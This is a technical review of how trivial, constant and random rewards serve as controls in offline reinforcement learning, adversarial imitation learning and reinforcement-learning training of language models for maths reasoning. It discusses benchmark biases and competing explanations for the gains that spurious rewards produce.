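Tasks with a goal can have a length bias even though success ends the recording. In the Meta-World experiments, Li and colleagues marked success as a final state, which the algorithm treats as staying safely in place forever. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps with no final state marked. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 88% with all rewards set to zero, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. The researchers added the end markers, and they note that the original benchmark runs every attempt for 500 steps and generally has no such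 bias.

HalfCheetah behaves differently because its episodes never end early. Every recording lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so surviving doesn't favour the better ones. In HalfCheetah-medium, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and 43.1 with zeros, and the latter is about the same as cloning (42.2). The gap between the two rewards is much larger in HalfCheetah-medium-expert, which mixes mediocre and expert recordings. A policy can stay within that dataset by imitating either kind, and ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 46.4 with zeros.

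Variety in the recorded data has a similar effect. Hopper-medium-replay comes from many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of which perform poorly. ATAC scored 101.5 on this dataset with the true reward, 65.7 with all rewards set to zero, and 48.1 with the negated reward.

### A second change in the Hopper and Walker2d experiments

A trivial-reward experiment is a clean control only if nothing but the reward changes. When Li and colleagues used a wrong reward, they also deleted the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data (Walker2d is a two-legged robot that can also fall). This was reasonable, because if the data include falls, falling counts as staying within the data. But the missing falls could then cause a difference in results between the true reward and a wrong one. To check this, they trained some agents with the true reward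 on data without the falls.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward, all data | True reward, no falls | Zero, no falls | Negated, no falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Hopper-medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |

ATAC's results hold up, since removing the falls barely changes its score with the true reward. In Walker2d, however, the extra column shows that CQL does just as badly with the true reward once the falls are removed, so its drop from 81.4 to 2.0 doesn't show how much the reward matters. The same is true in Hopper-medium-replay of IQL, the algorithm used in many preference-learning experiments.

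Tuning is another reason for caution. For every algorithm except one, Li and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the true reward, separately for each dataset and each reward used in training. They then trained new agents for the final results, which removes most of the bias from selecting lucky runs. But the choice of settings still gave the "zero reward" agents some information about the task. Someone without access to the true reward could not have tuned them this way and might get lower scores.

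### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues suggest that researchers evaluate offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and offer a formula for summing up the result:

estimated positive bias = J\* / max(J\* − lowest wrong-reward score, 0)

J\* is the estimated best possible score. If it is 100, ATAC's lowest score of 91.5 in Hopper-medium gives an estimate of 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 11.8. In HalfCheetah-medium-expert, the lowest score is 41.0, which gives 1.7. The resulting estimate is infinite when even the worst of the three rewards leads to a score of 100 or more, as with ATAC on the expert recordings for Hopper and Walker2d.

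A low bias estimate does not mean that a dataset is good for comparing learned rewards. In HalfCheetah-random, ATAC scores 2.2 with every wrong reward, so the estimate is 1.02, close to the value of 1 for a policy no better than random. But ATAC also scores 2.2 with the true reward, so no learned reward is likely to score much better than another. The bias estimate leaves out the true-reward score, so a researcher choosing a benchmark needs the degradation percentage, which includes it. The bias estimate is more useful for judging whether a dataset could train a decent policy without a reliable reward.

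### A flaw or a useful property

Shin and colleagues treat the success of trivial rewards as a flaw in the benchmarks. Li and colleagues agree that it complicates benchmarking, since an algorithm can look good at maximizing returns when it is mostly staying within favourable data. But they also see a useful property, describing offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. Their proof assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do, and it does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that survives.

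They suggest this could make training safer. If engineers delete every unsafe step from a dataset, a pessimistic policy should mostly avoid unsafe situations without any explicit penalty. They tested this on 16 simulated safety tasks, using the true reward and the filtered data. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, including one right at the limit. The best specialized safety algorithm for each task stayed within it on seven. But in the four tasks that involve moving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

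An algorithm that can tolerate a bad reward is useful to an engineer who needs a robot to hop forward and has recordings of robots hopping forward. But that combination of data and algorithm is little help to a researcher who wants to know which of two methods learned the better reward.

The robustness has a drawback for the engineer too. In Hopper, the negated reward penalizes staying upright and moving forward, but ATAC's policy does both. That helps if the minus sign was a mistake, but the policy would be useless to a user who wanted the robot to stop. Li and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that when recordings contain a social bias, relabelling them with a different reward may not remove it. This is a particular problem for reward learning, since the point of asking people for their preferences is to change what the agent does.

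A benchmark can avoid this problem by asking for behaviour that the recordings don't contain. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions in a version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, where every episode lasts exactly 200 steps. Episode length therefore couldn't indicate good performance, and copying the data would only reproduce random behaviour. They then used preferences to teach three different skills from the same recordings. The pole was upright and in view for 23 steps per episode in the data and 111 after training on that skill. Training on anticlockwise spinning raised the number of steps spent doing it from 72 to 190. The reward must have made the difference, because the data were identical for all three skills.

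### Whether preference-learning papers now run the control

Several later papers have responded to the warning, mostly by changing their data. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) write in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work in the field had relied on D4RL. Because of the problem with wrong rewards, they built new datasets from Meta-World and another set of simulated robots. Their method, LiRE, sorts segments into a ranked list instead of comparing separate pairs.

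In a task where the arm closes a box, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 93% of the time. The success rate was 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons and 52% with LiRE. A poor reward clearly hurts performance on this dataset, so the dataset can be used to compare reward-learning methods. In a drawer-opening task, policies succeeded 98% of the time with the standard model and 100% with the true reward. The model may have learned an excellent reward, or almost any reward may work on this dataset. Only a run with a trivial reward could show which explanation is right.

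*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects datasets that are "not learnable with incorrect rewards (random or constant)". *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL for most of its experiments, citing the survival instinct. Its data come from agents that explored without any task reward, so the data are unlikely to favour one task much over another.

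D4RL is still used. *LEASE* (2024) tests its method on D4RL's walking-robot and robot-hand tasks, and *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of D4RL with added human preferences and compares learned rewards with the true one on Hopper. The true reward is a useful reference for how well a policy can do with good information, but without a trivial reward as well, a reader can't tell how much of a learned reward's score came from the offline data.

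*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) also uses D4RL, but adds the correlation between learned and true rewards, a measure that doesn't depend on an offline algorithm. A constant reward can't do well on this measure because it doesn't vary. However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good policy, so the measure can only supplement the usual scores, not replace them.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes the most direct use of the control, adding two reference scores to every offline task. One comes from a policy trained on the true reward, and the other from a policy trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero. Both policies are trained with IQL, the same algorithm used for the learned rewards, so the comparison doesn't rely on a list of datasets that someone else checked with a different algorithm. The paper reports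 that the two references mark the upper and lower limits for most but not all tasks. They require two extra sets of training runs per task, a small addition to an experiment that already trains a policy for every method and random seed.

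## Constant rewards and episodes that end early

A constant reward can also produce a good policy in online learning, where the agent acts in the environment as it trains and has no recordings to copy. In this case, the agent learns from when its episodes end. Designers usually end an episode when the agent succeeds or fails, so an agent that only learns to prolong or shorten its episodes may already be doing the task.

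### The return of a constant reward

If an agent gets the same reward c on each of T steps, its return is

return = c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c

Multiplying this by γ and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves

return = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The fraction grows with T, so a positive c favours long episodes, a negative c favours short ones, and zero favours neither. Two examples, both with γ = 0.99 and a time limit of 1,000 steps, are a walking robot whose episode ends if it falls and a maze whose episode ends at the goal.

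| Constant reward | Return after 50 steps | Return after 1,000 steps | Best policy for the robot | Best policy for the maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 39.5 | 100.0 | Stay upright | Avoid the goal |
| −1 | −39.5 | −100.0 | Fall over at once | Take the shortest path |

In each task, a constant reward of one sign leads to sensible behaviour. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, likewise says that a reward-learning algorithm can solve either MountainCar or CartPole by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

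### The sign of a learned reward

This matters most in adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from an expert's demonstrations and not from the agent. The other is the agent's policy, which trains on a reward that rises with D. Two well-known algorithms of this kind are GAIL and AIRL. The common reward formulas differ in sign:

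| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three formulas give the highest reward to the actions that look most like the expert's. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these algorithms implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the episode ends. Zero is the worst possible reward under the first formula and the best possible under the second. This creates a termination bias, which pushes the agent to prolong episodes under the first formula and shorten them under the second, whatever the demonstrations contain.

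Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator that compares the two gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back. With the positive reward and γ = 0.99, the agent gets a higher return by taking the detour (2.44) than by copying the expert (1.78).

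Kostrikov and colleagues also ran a control with a trivial reward. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 for every state and action, which makes the positive reward a constant 0.69. With no demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning scored.

The figure of 1,000 probably reflects the bonus that Hopper's true reward includes for each step. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) puts the total bonus for a full-length episode at 1,000. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about that much, so the agent may have learned little beyond staying upright.

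AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but most rewards are negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert and D is therefore low. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

One remedy is to add an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If D were 0.5 in every state, including the absorbing one, every policy would earn 0.69 / (1 − 0.99), or about 69, whether or not the robot fell. In two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the agent with the positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the version with absorbing states quickly learned to imitate them.

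*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) supports this account with a much larger experiment, which trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. On those five, the positive reward did much better than the other formulas without absorbing states, but its advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added. Anyone who had compared the formulas only without absorbing states would have concluded that the positive reward led to better imitation.

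### A pair of tasks that no constant can solve

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test for this problem. The environment has three states. The agent can alternate between two of them for up to ten steps, or move to the third and end the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best policy is to keep alternating, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to end the episode.

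A constant positive reward solves EarlyTerm+ but fails EarlyTerm−, and a constant negative reward does the reverse. An algorithm has to learn from its demonstrations to pass both, so the lower of its two scores is the informative one.

Two of the three GAIL implementations tested matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three are supposed to be the same algorithm, and at least one of them would have looked excellent on either task alone.

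They also tested an implementation of the preference-learning method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Its performance ranged from random to expert on both tasks, depending on the random seed. The implementation compares segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks, so the comparisons provide no training signal. The reward network therefore stays at its random starting values throughout training, and in some runs these happen to favour the right behaviour.

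### Episodes that can end in failure

In the maze, only success ends the episode. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, used five grid worlds, three of which can also end in failure:

- Empty: reach the goal.
- DoorKey: fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal.
- GoToDoor: open the red door out of four. Opening any door ends the episode.
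- RedBlueDoors: open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode.
- DistShift: reach the goal without touching lava. Either ends the episode.

They trained agents with each reward formula, then trained agents again with the positive and negative formulas, this time with D fixed at 0.5. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs.

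| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

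The positive reward fails nearly everywhere because the agent stops receiving it when it finishes the task. Jena and colleagues work out when this happens for an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. An agent can follow the expert until one step from the goal, then alternate between wrong and right moves forever. This yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and researchers normally use values close to 1.

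An agent trained with a constant negative reward solves Empty every time, so a perfect score there is no evidence of imitation. It never solves RedBlueDoors, where the quickest way to end the episode is to open the blue door first, so the learned negative reward's 83% shows that the demonstrations helped. In DistShift, the absorbing-state method scores 76%, but a constant reward already scores 65%.

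GoToDoor is the least favourable result for absorbing states. The method scores 26%, which is about what an agent would get by opening a door regardless of its colour and is below the constant reward's 38%. However, the paper's text gives 25% for the constant reward, so that comparison is shaky. Jena and colleagues attribute the failure to the absorbing state being the same whichever door the agent opens, so a large reward for reaching it also rewards opening the wrong door.

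They conclude that the neutral reward, the formula used in AIRL, overcomes the bias in both directions, but their evidence covers only one. All five tasks require the agent to end the episode, so the early negative rewards that Kostrikov and colleagues warn about would push the agent at least partly in the right direction. A task like Hopper, where the agent must avoid ending the episode, would be a harder test.

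### Making every episode the same length

The simplest way to remove the signal is to make every episode the same length. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, a constant reward c gives every policy the same discounted return, about 100c. Training then can't improve the return, so a trained agent should do better than an untrained one only by luck.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed or hid early episode endings because they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance. In their simulated robot tasks, they replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In Atari, the game still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that the episode had ended. They also blacked out the score on the screen.

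The seals toolkit offers ready-made versions of common environments with such clues removed. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, the paper that describes the library, report results on five of them. In three, the designers had to switch early endings off:

| Task | Random policy | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −60 | 2,243 | 2,675 | 2,671 | 2,631 |
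| Walker | −22 | 2,512 | 722 | 2,643 | 2,673 |
| Ant | −356 | 1,953 | −110 | 2,126 | 2,408 |

GAIL's scores here are good evidence that it learned from the demonstrations, because staying upright no longer prolongs the episode. AIRL matches the expert on Hopper but scores close to random on Ant.

Later papers do not always make the episode length so clear. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives its five control tasks a maximum length of 500 steps. This does not rule out early endings, since the ordinary version of Hopper also has a maximum length and its episodes can still end early.

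The problem also occurs in methods without a discriminator. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes policies that learn to end episodes early because shorter episodes accumulate less cost. In its example, every state costs 10 except the successful final state, which costs 0. A slow success with six costly states costs 60, while a quick failure with three costs 30. Padding the failure to the same length by repeating its last state would raise its cost to 70, making it worse than the success.

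One possible problem with fixed-length episodes is the bonus for staying alive. If a fallen robot keeps receiving it, every policy gets 1,000 points on Hopper and 5,000 on Humanoid, according to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, and the floor of the metric rises by that amount. The random policy scores −60 in the seals version of Hopper, so fallen robots probably don't receive the bonus there.

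seals' *Utilities* includes a wrapper that replaces the end of an episode with an absorbing state, where the reward is zero by default. If a researcher puts the constant-reward control inside this wrapper, the agent receives the constant c until the episode would have ended and zero afterwards, which restores the bias from early termination. To avoid this, the absorbing state has to give c as well.

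The seals project page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, notes that most of the suite's fixed-length Atari games still show the score on screen, which is another way for reward information to leak.

### Agents that avoid dying because it is predictable

An agent that gets no signal when an episode ends can still see the game restart. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with a curiosity reward for poorly predicted observations, as in ICM and RND. The reward uses neither the score nor the end of the episode.

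The researchers removed the end signal because a reward of +1 per step alive is enough for a high score in some games, including Breakout. The curious agents avoided dying anyway. Death returns them to the start of the game, which earns them little reward because they have seen it many times and can predict it well. In Breakout, staying alive also leads to more complicated patterns of bricks, and breaking bricks scores points.

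One version of the curious agent outscored a random agent in 75% of the games, so a good Atari score is weak evidence that a learned reward captured people's preferences, even with the end signal removed. Curiosity depends on what the agent sees, so it isn't a trivial reward, and an agent given a constant reward would gain nothing from the restart. A curiosity-trained agent would still be a useful extra baseline for Atari.

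### Whether the ending is part of the task

Removing early endings arguably changes the task. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, documentation for a widely used set of environments, distinguishes termination, which is part of the environment's definition, from truncation, which an outside condition such as a time limit imposes. Falling over is a standard example of termination. A real robot that falls downstairs can't continue, so it is legitimate for an agent to learn from such an ending.

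Ending episodes early also makes training easier. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, did this partly because the early data would otherwise mostly show characters struggling on the ground. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, neither of two algorithms learned to walk without early endings. These are good reasons to keep them when the goal is a walking robot.

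The arguments for ending episodes early are less persuasive when the purpose is to measure what an algorithm learned from people. A designer had to choose the ending rule, and that rule may already specify much of the behaviour the algorithm is supposed to learn. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, ends an episode when the body's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the recording. This rule is sensible for efficiency, but it means that even a constant positive reward would favour following the recording. Absorbing states don't solve this because, according to the documentation for the imitation library, they only let all algorithms exploit the ending equally well.

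An agent can learn more about a task from episodes that end early when fewer policies avoid those endings. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots that a supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. Avoiding stops is enough to learn the task if the supervisor halts every action that differs from the best one, but many useless policies also avoid stops if the supervisor halts only a few bad actions. In one experiment, the supervisor intervened when a simulated lander descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

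By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or the preference-learning method on episodes of varying length. Its documentation allows an exception when the ending rule is simple and the task is complex, provided that researchers disclose that episode endings leak information about the reward. An example is a robot hand that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if the robot falls over. Researchers could also measure the leak by training one agent on +1 per step and another on −1 in the same environment, then reporting the better score next to that of the agent trained on the learned reward.

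## Random rewards in training language models to reason

A language model picks up most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers often then use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that earned a 1 more likely. If the model then does better on a test, the reward may not be the reason, because the model may already have had the skill. Similarly, in offline learning, good recordings can lead to a good policy despite a wrong reward.

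*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the true reward with each of four others. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, and scored it on MATH-500, which has 500 problems in areas such as algebra and number theory. The model scored 49.4% before training. The table shows how much each reward added to that score after 300 training steps.

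| Reward | Answers that get a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is strictly trivial. The format reward trains the model to put its answer in the format the grader requires, and the incorrect reward carries some information because many wrong answers are close to the right ones. Yet the random reward produced 74% of the gain from the true reward, more than the format reward produced.

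Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with the true reward. With the random and incorrect rewards, Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, however, improved clearly with all four non-random rewards.

The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, the random reward added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and the true reward added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which came out after the model, the true reward had a clear advantage over all the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so Shao and colleagues caution that differences below about 2 points may mean nothing.

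### How clipping could amplify a habit

Shao and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative advantage. A constant reward makes every advantage zero and leaves the model unchanged, so it is useless as a control here. A random reward does change the model, but each answer's expected advantage is zero, so the changes should cancel out over many problems. Even if most of the rewarded answers are right, a random reward doesn't favor right answers on average, because most of the penalized answers are right too.

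Clipping can upset this balance. GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and it limits how far they can move each token's probability:

ratio = new probability / old probability

With the usual limit of 20%, a reward has no further effect on a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds 1.2, but a penalty still lowers its probability. The reverse happens below 0.8. On average, random rewards therefore push a token back toward this range whenever it leaves. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to be pushed down, which is impossible, while a token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it exceeds 0.024. Overall, this favours tokens that were already likely.

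In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one likely habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, even though the model has no way to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the overall score would have risen to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%

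which accounts for about 10 of the 21.4 points.

Prompting gives more direct evidence. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, the untrained model's score rose to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Amplifying existing habits would thus help one model family and not another. Code can't be the full explanation, however, because the incorrect reward worked just as well on MATH-500 when the researchers gave it only for answers without Python.

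### The dispute over clipping

Shao and colleagues also trained with clipping disabled and saw no reliable gain from random rewards, although some runs improved a lot. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same Qwen model. With random rewards, its performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the expected reward more closely, but changed considerably under GRPO and PPO, which both use clipping. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, which makes a model's outputs less varied.

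Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training without clipping often improved the MATH-500 score, while training with it sometimes lowered the score. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because the unclipped part averages out to zero under random rewards, while even a small bias can build up over many updates. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence that it isn't necessary.

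Chen and colleagues instead propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure damage as the reward, relative to the group's average, that correct answers lose when a random reward replaces the true one. If n of G answers are correct,

expected damage = n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. In expectation, a random reward gives correct answers no more than the group's average, however many there are. The formula can explain why a strong model has less to lose, but not why it improves.

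Their experiments show the effect isn't unique to Qwen. The score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not show comparable gains.

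### Memorized test problems

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) checked for this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. A model that wasn't trained on a problem usually can't complete its text, let alone answer it.

| Model and test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right answer |
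|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Because LiveMathBench is newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the contrast is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500. It is not strong evidence that random rewards work by getting the model to recall the answers. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the same model on them. The model improved steadily with the true reward, but training with the random reward was unstable and produced no reliable gain. Contamination may not be the only reason for the difference, because the new problems are also unlike those in MATH-500. They are long calculations whose answers often have many decimal places.

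Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that memorization makes the right answers likely, and that clipping then makes likely answers even more likely.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. During training on the incorrect reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to assign higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 and lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo came to assign lower probability to both. They traced the effect in Qwen to a group of middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there.

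This supports the contamination account for Qwen on MATH-500, but the measurements of surprise come from the incorrect reward, which isn't a trivial reward. Yan and colleagues also classify a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right only because its formatting or reasoning had improved. Shao and colleagues report that the model stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, so it isn't relying only on stored answers.

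### A starting score that was too low

Some of the gain may come from how researchers measured the model before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than other evaluations of the same models. The reported starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was 49.4%, compared with about 64% in other evaluations.

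The appendix to Shao and colleagues' paper shows how much the prompt matters. The untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 55.8% with a prompt that just labels the question as a maths problem, and 63.2% with one from another research project. Its highest score, 68.8%, came with a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8%, only 2 points higher than the untrained model's best score.

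A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training by the same amount, in which case the gain would be real. The critics agreed that both models should ideally be tested in the same way. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the increase is not equal, because training with the default prompt, the maths label and the other project's prompt led to similar final scores even though the starting scores were almost 14 points apart. A good part of the 21.4-point gain therefore looks like recovery from a poor prompt, which requires no training.

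### Gains on newly generated problems

The most recent results are hard to explain by contamination or a poor prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) of OLMo2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model scored 2.5%. Training with the true reward raised this by an average of 79.5 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next stage, mid-training, uses more selective and task-focused data. Soon after it began, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. This gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. However, across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged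 from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

To test whether the answers or the model mattered more, Mao and colleagues recorded answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training checkpoint, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set of answers. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
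|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. But one run accounts for almost all of the gain in the second row. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, and 66.5 of those came from the run that reached 80.0%. The other 15 averaged about 0.4 points. The last row is more convincing, since removing its best run still leaves an average gain of almost 12 points.

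Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the score of a later mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training seems to have made the model better at using skills it already had, perhaps just by making it produce its answers more reliably.

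*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still treats the cause as an open question, partly because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings. Contamination is a good reason to distrust MATH-500 as a test of Qwen2.5 models, but it can't explain gains on new problems. Clipping can favour a model's existing habits, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that random rewards sometimes work without it. In each account, the model has to be nearly capable of the task beforehand. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that such surprising results depend on whether the pretrained model can already solve the task when allowed several attempts.

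### Using a random reward as a control

Researchers can measure what a reward contributes without settling the cause of the gains. As a control, they repeat the training run with a random reward and change nothing else. In Shao and colleagues' main experiment, the true reward beat this control by 7.7 points and majority voting beat it by 5.7. The format reward did 7.6 points worse than the control, although its gain of 13.8 points would look respectable alone. A published method that trains on a single example gained 26.0 points in the same set-up, only 4.6 more than random rewards.

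The control also needs more than one model family. On OLMo2-7B, random rewards had little effect in that experiment, so nearly all of the gain from training with the true reward can be attributed to that reward. Shao and colleagues found that the single-example method and another that trains on majority votes both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on other model families. Some extra models are uninformative, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning and barely improved even with the true reward.

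Several runs are necessary because the effect of random rewards varies widely between runs. If half of all runs produce a large gain, as in Mao and colleagues' early mid-training experiment, a single control run has a 50% chance of missing it. With five runs, the chance that all of them miss it is about 3%. The researcher also has to fix the number of training steps in advance and report the average over all runs, because choosing the best step or run by test score would reintroduce information about the correct answers.

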